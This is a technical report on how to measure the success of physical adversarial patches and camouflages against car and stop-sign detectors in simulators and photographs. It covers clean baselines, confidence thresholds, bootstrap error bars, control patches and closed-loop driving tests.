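| Victim and attack | Ordinary sign missed | Attacked sign missed (reported success rate) | Relative drop | Absolute drop |
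|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 14.4% | 4.8 points |
| YOLOv2, redesigned RP2 | 66.4% | 87.8% | 63.6% | 21.4 points |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 20.2% | 14.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2 points |

RP2 on YOLOv2 has a much higher reported success rate than FTE on YOLOv5, but it causes a smaller drop in detections by either measure. YOLOv5 detects the ordinary sign from much farther away, so it has fewer misses before the attack, and FTE removes more of its detections than RP2 removes of YOLOv2's.

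The weak baseline also hides how much better the redesigned attack is. The detector already fails on two-thirds of the clean images, and the reported rate counts those failures as attack successes. As a result, the reported rate rises only from 71.2% to 87.8%, while the relative drop in detection more than quadruples.

Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in every range, so there was nothing to correct, and all the formulas agree.

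The nine separate rates also narrow the bounds on the hidden share, which could be anything from 14.4% to 100% based on the averages alone. YOLOv2 found every ordinary sign within 10 metres, so every miss under attack there would be a hidden sign. Beyond 20 metres it found none, so the attack had no detected signs to hide. Only the two ranges in between are uncertain. If the frames had been paired, the hidden share would have been between 17% and 35%. Publishing c and a for each distance helps readers a lot, even when a paper can't include every frame.

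### Averaging over distances where the victim sees nothing

More than half of the ranges in this test give no information about the attack. The detector misses even an ordinary sign at 40 metres, so its missing an attacked sign there doesn't show whether the attack works. Each of these ranges still counts as a complete success in the raw miss rate.

The experimenter can therefore raise the success rate by moving the camera back. For RP2 on YOLOv2, the average raw miss rate is 35% if the test stops at 20 metres and 71% if it stops at 45 metres. If YOLOv2 still detects nothing beyond 45 metres, continuing to 100 metres in 5-metre steps would raise the average to 87%.

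The absolute drop errs in the other direction. It is 10.9 points over the first 20 metres but 4.8 over all 45, because the ranges beyond 20 metres add zeros to both the clean and attacked averages. The relative drop is 14.4% in both cases if the experimenter averages the detection rates before dividing. Dividing within each range first gives 8.6% for the four nearest ranges and no value for the rest, where the clean rate is zero.

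Even the relative drop depends on how much weight each distance range gets. The nearest range is only one metre long and the others are five, but a simple average counts them equally. A car driving at constant speed spends five times as long in each of the longer ranges. Weighting the ranges by length lowers the relative drop for RP2 on YOLOv2 from 14.4% to 4.5%, because most of the attack's effect was in the nearest range. Neither weighting is wrong, but a paper has to state which one it used.

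Averages of this kind are still standard in tests of vehicle camouflage. *R-PGA* (2026) compares several camouflages in CARLA on 4,320 images each and gives the AP50 for different camera pitches, averaged over weather and distance. Such an average is fine for ranking attacks on one victim detector, since every attack is tested on the same empty frames. It is misleading when someone subtracts it from 100 and calls the result a success rate, or uses it to compare victim detectors with different detection ranges.

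One remedy is to average only over conditions in which the victim usually finds the clean target. The cut-off should be fixed in advance, for example at a clean detection rate of at least 80%. With YOLOv2, that cut-off would leave only the two ranges within 10 metres, and their relative drop of 26% would be quite wrong for the whole approach.

A simulator's rendering alone may keep the detector from finding anything in a distance range, even without an attack. The attack is then untested at that range. It would be wrong to count the range as a success for the attack, or to drop it and conclude that the attack doesn't matter at long distances.

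### Error bars from twenty scenes

Eykholt and colleagues counted 146 misses in 230 frames, but the frames come from a few seconds of video and so aren't independent. If YOLOv2 misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, which is almost the same picture. The 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for independent frames, so here it is probably larger.

Their results for a different attack, stickers that make YOLOv2 detect a stop sign where there is none, suggest how much success rates can vary between videos. Across several independent videos, YOLOv2 detected a nonexistent sign in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. A margin of error calculated from the frames of a single video could not have predicted this 54-point spread, because measuring variation between videos requires more than one.

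The same is true of scenes in a simulator. Suppose the experimenter renders 20 scenes with 10 frames each, and the detector again finds the car in 60% of clean frames and 45% of attacked ones. The results might look like this:

| Number of scenes | Clean detections per scene | Attacked detections per scene |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The relative drop is 25%, because the detector loses 30 of its 120 clean detections. Treating those 120 frames as independent gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 33%. But the table shows that the attack had an effect in only four scenes. If the experimenter had chosen two more or two fewer scenes like those, the result would have been very different.

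A simple way to allow for this is to resample whole scenes, a method known as a cluster bootstrap:

1. **Draw 20 scenes at random from the 20, with replacement.** Some scenes will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each scene brings all its frames with it, clean and attacked.
2. **Recalculate the ratio.** Add up the clean and the attacked detections in the drawn scenes and compute 1 − a/c.
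3. **Repeat this several thousand times.** The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

For these 20 scenes, the interval runs from roughly 5% to 50%. The textbook formula for the error of a ratio gives nearly the same answer. It uses the difference dᵢ = aᵢ − R·cᵢ for each scene, where aᵢ and cᵢ are the numbers of attacked and clean detections in that scene and R is the overall ratio a/c, here 0.75. With n scenes and an average of c̄ clean detections per scene, the standard error is

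√(Σdᵢ² / (n − 1)) / (c̄ × √n)

The squared differences add up to 175 and c̄ is 6, so the standard error is 0.11. With only 20 scenes, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96, so the margin is 24 points either way.

This interval is three times as wide as the one that treated the frames as independent. The 120 frames effectively contain as much information as 15 independent ones. Rendering 100 frames per scene instead of 10 would hardly narrow the interval, because the extra frames would mostly repeat the first ten. Rendering 80 scenes would roughly halve it. Some of Armory's CARLA test sets have only 15 or 20 images, so their success rates are likely to be about as uncertain, or more uncertain where the clean baseline is weaker.

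A low clean rate widens the interval because scenes in which the victim never detects the clean car add nothing to the ratio. This example has eight such scenes out of 20. If some random draws contain no clean detections, the ratio is undefined for them, which is a sign that the test can't support a relative measure.

The scenes may also be related. Twenty scenes with the same car on the same street are closer to one independent scene than to twenty, at least for estimating how the attack would do on another car. The experimenter then has to resample cars or streets instead of individual scenes. With only three of either, as in PADetBench, no formula can give a reliable interval for cars or streets in general.

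To test whether one attack is stronger than another, the experimenter should run both on the same scenes. Each random draw should also use the same scenes for both attacks, and the experimenter should record the difference between their success rates in that draw. Scenes in which the detector misses the clean car affect both attacks alike, so the interval for the difference is often narrower than the two separate intervals would suggest.

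The same caution applies to YOLOv2 detecting the attacked stop sign more often than the ordinary one between 10 and 20 metres. From 10 to 15 metres, the difference was 4.9 percentage points. With 400 independent frames for each sign, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points, but video frames aren't independent, so the real margin is probably larger. Chance, or a small difference in light or camera position between the two recordings, is a better explanation than the attack pattern helping the detector.

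## Confidence thresholds and detections that barely pass

The formulas for attack success treat a detection as all or nothing. At a threshold of 0.5, cars with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.55 both count as detected. If the simulator's rendering lowers the victim's score for a car from 0.9 to 0.55, the clean detection rate stays the same, but almost any change to the car's paint could now push the score below the threshold. The confidence margin (the clean score minus the threshold) has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.05.

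Dividing by the clean detection rate corrects for cars that the victim detector missed even without the attack, but not for cars that it detected with confidence barely above the threshold.

### The same push on two sets of scores

Suppose a victim runs on 100 photographs of cars and on 100 matching rendered frames, and a camouflage lowers every score by exactly 0.2:

| Clean score | Score under attack | Cars in photographs | Cars in rendered frames |
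|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 35 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the victim detector finds 96 clean cars in the photographs and 96 in the rendered frames. The camouflage hides only the cars that had scored 0.60, of which there are 6 in the photographs and 60 in the rendered frames. The success rate, computed as the relative drop in detections, is therefore 6% on the photographs and 63% on the rendered frames, even though the attack and the clean detection rate are the same for both.

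An attack that lowers each car's score by d hides the cars whose clean scores lie between the threshold t and t + d. The success rate is the number of these cars divided by the number whose clean scores are at least t. It therefore depends as much on how many clean scores are just above the threshold as on the attack.

Attacks can also be defined as equally strong if they lower the raw number behind the score, rather than the score itself, by the same amount. Many detectors compute the score by passing a raw number x through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes it between 0 and 1. An attack that lowers x by 1 reduces a score of 0.95 to 0.87, but a score of 0.60 to 0.36. High scores therefore change less, but the attack still hides 6 cars in the photographs and 60 in the rendered frames.

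### How confidence changes under domain shift

Most research on this question is about calibration. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that work across different kinds of images, concludes that calibration often breaks under domain shift. A detector may give wrong boxes high scores or correct boxes low ones, and the error can differ by class, object size and image region. Low scores on correct boxes make an attack look stronger than it would on photographs, while inflated scores can make it look weaker.

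One detector can be overconfident and another underconfident on the same images. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors* (2023) trained Faster R-CNN and ATSS on nuImages, a set of driving photographs, and tested them on another set of driving photographs that includes night scenes and bad weather. Faster R-CNN was overconfident on the test photographs, and ATSS was underconfident.

In the same experiment, the paper sets a confidence threshold for each class on nuImages, using a rule that normally balances missed objects against false boxes. With these thresholds, Faster R-CNN missed 58% of the objects in the new photographs, while only 13% of its boxes were false. (The paper's system can also reject an entire image, which adds some misses.) The nuImages thresholds were probably too strict for the new photographs, even though the detector was overconfident about the boxes it produced.

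Darkness has a similar effect. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set YOLOv8's threshold on clear-day photographs so that the detector would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night.

These experiments show that a threshold chosen on one set of images can behave very differently on another. They all used photographs, so they don't measure how far scores fall in CARLA.

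A published calibration error doesn't measure the confidence margin, so it can't replace that measurement. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, tested a detector on clear street photographs and on versions with synthetic fog. In fog, its calibration error improved slightly, from 20.3% to 18.5%, while a combined measure of misses, false boxes and badly placed boxes worsened from 57% to 69%. A well-calibrated detector should give lower confidence scores when it is right less often, so its margins can shrink even if its calibration stays good.

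Calibration error is also computed over all the boxes, including the many with scores near zero that have nothing to do with the target. When *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors* padded Faster R-CNN's output with dummy boxes, up to 500 per image, the calibration error fell from 15.1% to 0.9% and AP didn't change.

An experimenter who wants to know how far detections exceed the confidence threshold has to look at the scores of the correct boxes on the target car, in both rendered frames and comparable photographs. This applies even to victim detectors adapted to the simulator, because according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, calibration can get worse even when adaptation has aligned the network's internal features across the two kinds of images. A fine-tuned detector that finds 99% of clean cars might detect many of them with scores barely above the threshold.

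### Why AP50 and the success rate disagree

AP50 is largely unaffected by how far a detection's score is above the confidence threshold, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on their values. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) point out in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that compressing all of a detector's scores into a narrow range would not change its AP, as long as their order stayed the same.

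Suppose 100 frames contain one car each, and a patch lowers every car's score from 0.9 to 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses every car, so the attack success rate is 100%. AP50 is still 100% if no false box scores above 0.4, because the correct boxes still rank first.

AP50 can also fall while the success rate stays at zero. Suppose a camouflage leaves every car's score at 0.8 but makes the victim put 100 false boxes with scores of 0.9 on the road and the buildings. The victim still finds all 100 cars, so the success rate is zero. The false boxes rank above the cars, so only 100 of the first 200 boxes are right once the last car is counted. Precision never gets above 0.5, and AP50 falls to 50%. Oksuz and colleagues give a similar example, in which a detector finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box to each. Its AP is 0.5, the same as that of a detector that finds half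 the objects and makes no false boxes.

Li and colleagues print both measures for their fine-tuned YOLO detectors. These are their results for CARLA's Town03 map, with attacks optimised in Town05:

| Target car in Town03 | YOLOv5 AP50 | YOLOv5 ASR | YOLOv3 AP50 | YOLOv3 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 99.1% | – | 99.3% | – |
| Random patch | 58.2% | 64.2% | 95.9% | 65.8% |
| Adversarial patch | 37.2% | 74.7% | 73.6% | 76.1% |
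| DAS camouflage | 49.5% | 91.5% | 54.9% | 88.3% |
| TPA camouflage | 50.6% | 87.8% | 56.9% | 86.7% |

With a random patch on the car, YOLOv3 has an AP50 of 95.9%, but the attack success rate is 65.8%. An AP50 that high requires acceptable boxes on at least about 96% of the cars, while the success rate implies that YOLOv3 found only about a third of them.

The most likely explanation, as with the DAS camouflage in Town04, is that most of the boxes scored too low to count as detections. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues don't state their threshold for counting a car as detected. If it is right, a low enough threshold would cut the success rate from 66% to about 4% or less with the same patch and frames.

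In Town04, the random patch had almost the same success rate against YOLOv3, 66.8%, but AP50 was only 45.4%, so either many of the boxes had disappeared or false boxes outranked them. A reader who saw only the success rates would think the patch had the same effect in both towns.

There are other possible explanations. Li and colleagues may have included other cars in the traffic when they computed AP50, which would have raised the score because those cars carried no patch. There could also be a misprint, since the captions of both tables mention NDS, a score from the nuScenes dataset, but the columns contain ASR. But a single wrong number can't explain why AP50 and ASR add up to more than 100% in all eight attack results in the table. Whenever that happens and both scores cover the same cars, some cars must have boxes that count towards AP50 but not as detections. Readers can run the same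 check on any paper that reports both scores.

PADetBench raises a related problem, that an attack can lower a score substantially without taking it below the threshold. To capture this, it uses mAP averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which it describes as confidence thresholds. In the usual version of this metric, from COCO, these are IoU cut-offs, like the 0.5 in mAP50, so the average doesn't solve the problem. If a camouflage lowers a car's score from 0.95 to 0.55 and leaves its box in place, the average changes only if false boxes now score higher than the car's.

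### The same threshold on different detectors

Published confidence thresholds vary widely. Kuzucu and colleagues found that calibration studies commonly use 0.3 and sometimes 0.5, and Oksuz and colleagues cite a video detector that uses 0.8 to save time.

Even a shared threshold can treat detectors very differently. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors* ran Faster R-CNN and ATSS on COCO photographs, which contained 7.3 objects each on average:

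| Threshold | Faster R-CNN, boxes per image | Faster R-CNN, AP | ATSS, boxes per image | ATSS, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 39.9 | 86.4 | 42.8 |
| 0.3 | 11.2 | 38.0 | 5.2 | 35.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 36.1 | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 33.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

ATSS is slightly more accurate than the other detector when all the boxes count. But at a threshold of 0.5, it keeps only two boxes per image, so it must miss most of the objects even without an attack or a simulator. If an attack test used 0.5 for both detectors, ATSS would have a weak clean baseline only because it gives its boxes lower scores.

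### Keeping the deployment threshold

If the attacked detector comes from a real product, its developers have already chosen a threshold, and the rest of the driving software acts only on boxes that pass it. Keeping that threshold shows which cars the software would ignore, and it prevents the experimenter from choosing one that makes the attack look good.

The argument is weaker in a simulator, because the developers chose the threshold for photographs, and on rendered frames it may let through far fewer correct boxes. Also, most detectors attacked in published tests are public ones that nobody has deployed. For them, 0.5 is only a convention, and the experimenter might as well choose a threshold that suits the detector.

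### Retuning on clean rendered frames

The experimenter can instead choose a new threshold using clean rendered frames, but this requires a criterion other than AP. Kuzucu and colleagues note that AP is highest with no threshold, because extra low-scoring boxes can raise it but never lower it.

Oksuz and colleagues propose a measure that does have a best threshold. It combines missed objects, false boxes and badly placed boxes:

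LRP error = (sum of placement errors + false boxes + missed objects) / (correct boxes + false boxes + missed objects)

With an IoU cut-off of 0.5, the placement error of a correct box is (1 − IoU)/0.5. It is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a box exactly at the cut-off.

The detector in the first example of this report returned five boxes for four cars. Suppose its correct boxes all have an IoU of 0.8, which gives each a placement error of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, it has three correct boxes, one false box and one missed car, so the error is (1.2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.64. At 0.8, it has two correct boxes and two missed cars, so the error is 0.70. At 0.2, the duplicate box counts as a second false one, which again gives an error of 0.70. Of these three thresholds, 0.5 has the lowest error. In practice, the experimenter tries every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

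Taylor and colleagues use a different rule, which fixes the share of missed objects. For n clean images with an average miss rate R, they take the highest threshold that satisfies

R × n/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ the permitted miss rate

The extra term allows for small samples. If the permitted rate is 20%, the observed rate can be at most 19.6% with 200 images and 16% with 20. The rule assumes that the test images resemble those used for tuning and that the images are independent, which twenty frames of one scene are not.

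They tried this on photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand. With one threshold for all conditions, the detector missed 25% of the objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed about 19% in every condition and produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false boxes per image. At night, in the other dataset, the detector produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image when its threshold was set to meet the same target. A detector that draws 117 false boxes per image is not a sensible choice of detector to attack, so a paper that retunes the threshold should also report the false boxes.

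The tuning frames have to match the test scenes. When Kuzucu and colleagues used photographs from a different dataset to fit a correction for a COCO detector's scores, the detector's calibration error on COCO rose from 12.8% to 14.2%. Fitting the same kind of correction on separate COCO images reduced the error to 1.3%. The experimenter should settle both the scenes and the threshold before running the attack.

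Retuning can correct the clean detection rate but can't restore the margins. In the example with 100 cars, the victim finds 96 clean cars in photographs and 96 in rendered frames, so a rule based on clean misses would leave the success rates at 6% and 63%. Recalibrating the scores wouldn't help either. If the correction preserves their order and the experimenter moves the threshold with them, the same cars pass as before.

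### Reporting a curve

The third option is to plot the detection rate against the threshold, with one line for clean frames and another for attacked frames. These are three points from such a curve for the same 100 cars:

| Threshold | Photographs, clean to attacked | Success rate | Rendered frames, clean to attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 to 96 | 4% | 100 to 96 | 4% |
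| 0.5 | 96 to 90 | 6% | 96 to 36 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 90 to 40 | 56% | 36 to 6 | 83% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the attack looks equally weak in both sets. The 63% success rate at 0.5 comes from cars that the victim detector still detects with moderate confidence. If the attack had removed the boxes, the success rate would also be high at 0.3. The curve therefore shows whether an attack hides the car or only somewhat lowers the detector's confidence.

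Plotting the detection rate against the confidence threshold takes no extra rendering. For each frame, the experimenter saves the highest score among the "car" boxes that overlap the target with an IoU of at least 0.5, or zero if there are none. The detection rate at any threshold is the share of frames whose saved score reaches it. The software has to keep low-scoring boxes, because a script that drops boxes below 0.25 would cut off the part of the curve that shows whether the box is gone or just has a low score. Taylor and colleagues kept everything above 0.001.

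At very low thresholds, the curve means little on its own, because a detector that keeps boxes with almost no confidence will cover most cars by accident. Plotting the number of false boxes per image at each threshold shows where this begins.

In *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in CARLA, with an adversarial pattern mounted under the sign, and ran YOLOv3 on the nine-second video. The detector never lost the sign without a pattern, and missed it 59% of the time with the strongest one. They also plotted the confidence score over about 90 frames, which shows how it changed during the approach as well as how often it fell below the threshold.

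A curve doesn't give a single number for an abstract or a comparison table, and authors who choose a point on it after seeing the results can pick the most impressive one. The curve works best alongside a main threshold fixed in advance, either the deployment threshold or one tuned on clean frames.

With paired frames, the experimenter can also subtract the attacked score from the clean score for each pair and report the median drop. In the example, it is 0.2 for both photographs and rendered frames, which correctly shows that the attack was equally strong on both. The median drop is useful for comparing attacks on one victim but less so for comparing victims, because a drop of 0.2 can matter much more for a detector like ATSS, whose scores are already low.

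## Using controls to separate the attack from the detector's fragility

When a detector has small confidence margins, almost any change to a car can hide it, so a high success rate doesn't show that the optimised pattern mattered. To find out what the pattern contributed, the experimenter renders the same frames with something else in its place and counts the misses again. There are several such controls, and each rules out a different alternative explanation for the misses.

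### Rendering the clean scene twice

The easiest control uses no patch. The experimenter renders every clean frame again with a new random seed, the number that determines the simulator's random choices, such as where other traffic drives. A chance flip occurs when the victim detector finds the target car in one version but misses it in the other.

Detectors flip surprisingly often. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, ran four detectors on street videos and compared neighbouring frames, taken about 0.03 seconds apart. In one pair, Mask R-CNN found a man and missed a woman in the first frame, then did the reverse in the second. They measured consistency as

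(objects in both frames − objects found in only one of them) / objects in both frames

The average for a video ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. So out of 100 people visible in both frames, the detector found between 3 and 17 in only one frame. Movement explains only some of this. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) used a static scene of 3D models and removed video compression and flickering light, but the number of detected objects still changed from frame to frame.

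CARLA doesn't always repeat a scene exactly. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) ran the same scenarios repeatedly and found cars and pedestrians up to 59 cm from their average positions. In a frame 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a 59 cm shift would move a car 20 metres away by up to 19 pixels, about a third of the car's width. The deviation stayed within 1 cm only when the computer used at most 75% of its capacity and the run ended at the first collision.

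Such differences are less likely with a parked car and a fixed camera. Rendering some frames twice with the same seed is still a useful check, because if those images differ, the clean and attacked frames aren't properly paired either.

### Replacing the patch with something harmless

A plain grey or white patch of the same size, in the same place, tests the effect of occlusion. If the detector misses the car as often with the plain patch as with the adversarial one, covering that part of the car is enough to explain the misses.

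In photographs, covering part of an object sometimes has no effect on detection. *Eigenpatches* (2023) put patches on people. The detector's mAP50 was about 0.73 without patches, 0.74 with plain patches in eleven shades of grey, and 0.46 with optimised patches, so occlusion explains none of the drop. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) also uses patches in several shades of grey to measure the effect of occlusion.

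*Suppress with a Patch* (2022) builds this control into its success rate by comparing the adversarial patch with a white patch instead of a clean image. This removes the effect of occlusion, but a paper that does this should also report how many objects the white patch hides.

To check whether the detector fails on any bold, unfamiliar pattern, the experimenter needs a control patch of random noise or a natural image rather than a plain patch. Its colours and contrast should be similar to the attack's, as with the city art that Xu and colleagues put on their screen.

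A control pattern has to match the adversarial one closely, as the early camouflage experiment by Wu and colleagues shows. They made mosaics by enlarging each pixel of a small random pattern into a sharp square and repeating the pattern over the car. These random mosaics lowered the detection rate 65% as much as the optimised mosaic did. When they instead blurred a random pattern by stretching it smoothly over the car, the rate fell by only 3 points, or 6% of the optimised mosaic's drop. Shuffling blocks of the adversarial patch is one way to get a close match, because it keeps the patch's colours and much of its contrast.

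The last control is an adversarial patch made for another detector. If it hides as many cars as the new patch, the victim is vulnerable to adversarial patterns in general, and optimising the new patch against the victim gained nothing. An attacker then wouldn't need access to the victim. The borrowed patch should target the same kind of object, since one made to hide people may fail on cars for reasons unrelated to the victim.

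One example of each control isn't enough. *Suppress with a Patch* also optimised ten patches with identical settings but different random seeds, and their success rates varied. Random patterns also vary in how well they work, so the experimenter should test several and report both the average and the spread. The strongest of 100 random patterns is not a fair random control, because picking it is a simple form of optimisation. Wu and colleagues' search starts this way, generating 100 random textures and keeping the 20 that work best.

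### Calculating the excess effect

The excess effect is the failure rate under attack minus the failure rate under a matched control. In this invented example, the experimenter renders 200 frames of one car in each version:

| What is on the car | Cars missed | Failure rate | Excess effect of the optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20% | 50 points |
| Nothing, new seed | 42 | 21% | 49 points |
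| Plain grey patch | 64 | 32% | 38 points |
| Random noise patch | 90 | 45% | 25 points |
| Patch made for another detector | 116 | 58% | 12 points |
| Optimised patch | 140 | 70% | – |

Reporting the raw miss rate would put attack success at 70%. Which control's miss rate to subtract depends on the claim being tested. The difference is 25 points if the claim is that optimised patterns hide cars better than ordinary loud ones, and 12 points if the claim is that optimising against this victim matters. The second claim is much less secure because, even with 200 independent frames, the margin of error on the 12 points would be roughly 9 points if the experimenter ignored the pairing.

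A second clean rendering shows how many cars the victim loses by chance, but the change in the total understates this because chance flips go both ways. Suppose the victim misses 14 cars that it found in the first rendering and finds 12 that it had missed. The number of missed cars rises by only two, but 14 of the 160 cars found in the first rendering have disappeared, so the hidden share is 9% without a patch. If the optimised patch hides 108 of those 160 cars, or 68%, readers need the 9% for comparison.

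### When subtraction misleads

The excess effect can't be large if the control already hides nearly every car. Suppose noise hides 92% of the cars and the attack hides 98%. The excess effect is 6 points, the same as for an attack that hides 26% of the cars when noise hides 20%. But the first attack removed 75% of the detections that remained under noise, while the second removed 7.5%.

Reporting the relative drop from the control, 1 − (detections under attack / detections under control), therefore also helps. For example, Li and colleagues' optimised patch had a success rate only 11 percentage points higher than their random patch on YOLOv5, but it removed about 45% of the detections that remained under the random patch.

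This ratio is unreliable when the control leaves few detections, because its denominator is then small. In that case it is better to redo the test with a smaller patch or closer views, so that the detector usually finds the car with the control on it. Otherwise the experiment can't show much about the attack, whatever formula is used.

Subtraction can also exaggerate the attack's effect. Suppose every clean car scores 0.60, the detection threshold is 0.50, noise lowers the scores by 0.08, and the attack lowers them by 0.12. The detector would find every car with noise and none with the attack, so the excess effect would be 100 percentage points, although the two patterns' effects on the score differ by only 0.04. Plotting the detection rate against the threshold for both the control and the attack would reveal this.

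### How much do published controls explain?

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested three harmless patches alongside their attack, AdvAD. They optimised AdvAD against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, and pasted each patch onto the objects in COCO photographs. AdvPatch is an older attack that they trained on a small version of YOLOv5. The scores are mAP at an IoU cut-off of 0.45:

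| Patch | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1 | 56.2 | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| Grey | 58.9 | 56.9 | 47.0 | 54.2 |
| White | 53.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 | 50.5 |
| AdvPatch | 25.2 | 37.5 | 33.6 | 32.1 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 32.1 | 29.3 | 28.3 |

AdvAD's average is 22 points below the white patch's and 28 below the noise patch's, so occlusion and unfamiliar texture can't explain the whole result. Because the white and noise patches differ by six points, one harmless patch isn't enough as a control.

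The table has no scores for clean images, so readers can't work out what share of the total drop the controls account for. The white patch would account for 30% of AdvAD's drop if the clean average were 60, and 47% if it were 70.

AdvPatch can serve as a control when the victim is Faster R-CNN, because it was optimised against a different detector. It scores 12 points below the white patch, and AdvAD scores 16 points below. A pattern never optimised against Faster R-CNN therefore produces about three-quarters of AdvAD's effect beyond the white patch.

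Zhu and colleagues also put AdvAD on trucks in CARLA, but they show only example images, with no detection rates. Their controls are good evidence about photographs, but how a white or noisy patch affects the same detectors in rendered frames remains unknown.

For rendered frames, the random-noise set that Lian and colleagues made for PADetBench is more useful. These are recall figures for five of their detectors, with two calculations from them:

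| Detector | Clean | Noise | ACTIVE | Share of ACTIVE's drop that noise also causes | Relative drop from noise to ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 74.6% | 32.8% | 23.2% | 81% | 29% |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% | 47.9% | 26.8% | 63% | 44% |
| VarifocalNet | 97.7% | 80.2% | 48.6% | 36% | 39% |
| RepPoints | 97.8% | 90.3% | 59.5% | 20% | 34% |
| YOLOv7 | 96.2% | 92.4% | 93.1% | over 100% | −1% |

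DETR and Faster R-CNN have the weakest clean recall of the five detectors, and noise alone causes most of their drop, as we would expect from fragile detectors. With noise as the baseline, ACTIVE has a smaller relative effect on DETR than on VarifocalNet or RepPoints, although DETR looked like the easiest detector to attack when the clean car was the baseline. On YOLOv7, noise does slightly more damage than the attack.

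Some attacks do worse than noise even on a fragile detector. Five of the eight vehicle attacks left Faster R-CNN with a higher recall than noise did, including FCA (59.5% recall) and DTA (49.3%), which were both designed to hide cars. These comparisons are approximate because all the vehicle attacks share one noise set, which can't match each attack's colours and coarseness.

Lian and colleagues also tested random textures and CAMOU, an early vehicle camouflage developed in CARLA, on their easier frames. On YOLOv7, the random texture lowered the score by 8 points, CAMOU by 10 and ACTIVE by 52. On YOLOv3, the drops were 20, 24 and 63 points. In these scenes, optimisation clearly added a lot to ACTIVE's effect but little to CAMOU's.

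The results for the mosaics by Wu and colleagues fall in between. Across four combinations of square size and repetition, random colours caused 50% to 73% of the drop that optimised colours did. Optimisation helped every time, but choosing a sharp, repeating mosaic mattered at least as much.

A control can also show that an attack barely works. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) tested DPatch, an earlier attack, with its pixels limited to the normal range of colour values, and found it only marginally better than a random image. Under the same limit, the paper's own patch reduced the detector's mAP from as much as 55.4 without a patch to as little as 7.2.

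### If a random patch hides the car, isn't that dangerous too?

Real cars carry advertising, stickers and bicycles, and a detector that misses cars carrying them is unsafe even if nobody is trying to fool it. An attacker could also use a brightly patterned poster instead of optimising a patch. Anyone who finds that a random patch hides most cars should report it prominently.

But this finding doesn't support the claim that the optimised attack works. If a bug made the optimiser return random colours, the test on such a victim would still produce a high success rate, so a high rate alone can't show that the optimiser found anything. Only the difference in success rate between the optimised patch and matched random patches can show that.

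The two problems also need different remedies. A developer whose detector misses cars with random patches would probably start by training it on more cars with stickers and unusual paint, but that might not stop an attacker who optimises a new pattern against the retrained detector.

The safety finding from a simulator needs a separate check, because the detector may be fragile only on rendered frames. The experimenter can print the random patch, stick it on a real car and photograph the car with and without it, from the same positions as in the simulator. If the detector finds the car in those photographs, its failure in the simulator is weak evidence of how it would perform on real roads. If it misses the car there too, it has a real weakness, and no adversarial pattern is needed to demonstrate it.

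## Testing the whole driving system

An attack that hides far more cars than its controls do may still never cause an accident, because driving software doesn't act on single frames. Some experiments therefore let the victim drive a simulated car and count how often it collides or runs a stop sign. In these closed-loop tests, the victim's output moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next camera image.

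### The clean failure rate

The clean failure rate is the share of runs without an attack in which the car fails. If the car hits something in 3 of 10 unattacked runs on a route, the route's clean failure rate is 30%. The definition of failure has to be the same with and without the attack. For example, if the attack is meant to make the car stop for no reason, a needless stop is the failure to count in the clean runs too.

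If the unattacked car fails in 8 of 10 runs, the attack can cause at most two more failures. A paper could still report a 100% success rate if the attacked car fails in all ten. Averaging over several routes can hide this problem. Suppose the unattacked car always fails on four of ten routes and never on the other six. Its average failure rate is 40%, but tests can measure the attack's effect only on the other six routes, where they can measure it in full.

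*Off the Rails* (2026) includes an example from NAVSIM, which tests route-planning networks on recordings of real driving. On one recording, two of the four planners had a collision rate of 16.7% without a patch, and an adversarial patch raised it to 33.3%. The paper reports a 100% attack success rate for this patch on all four planners. But a patch with a random texture also scored 100% on one of the four, without changing the collision rate.

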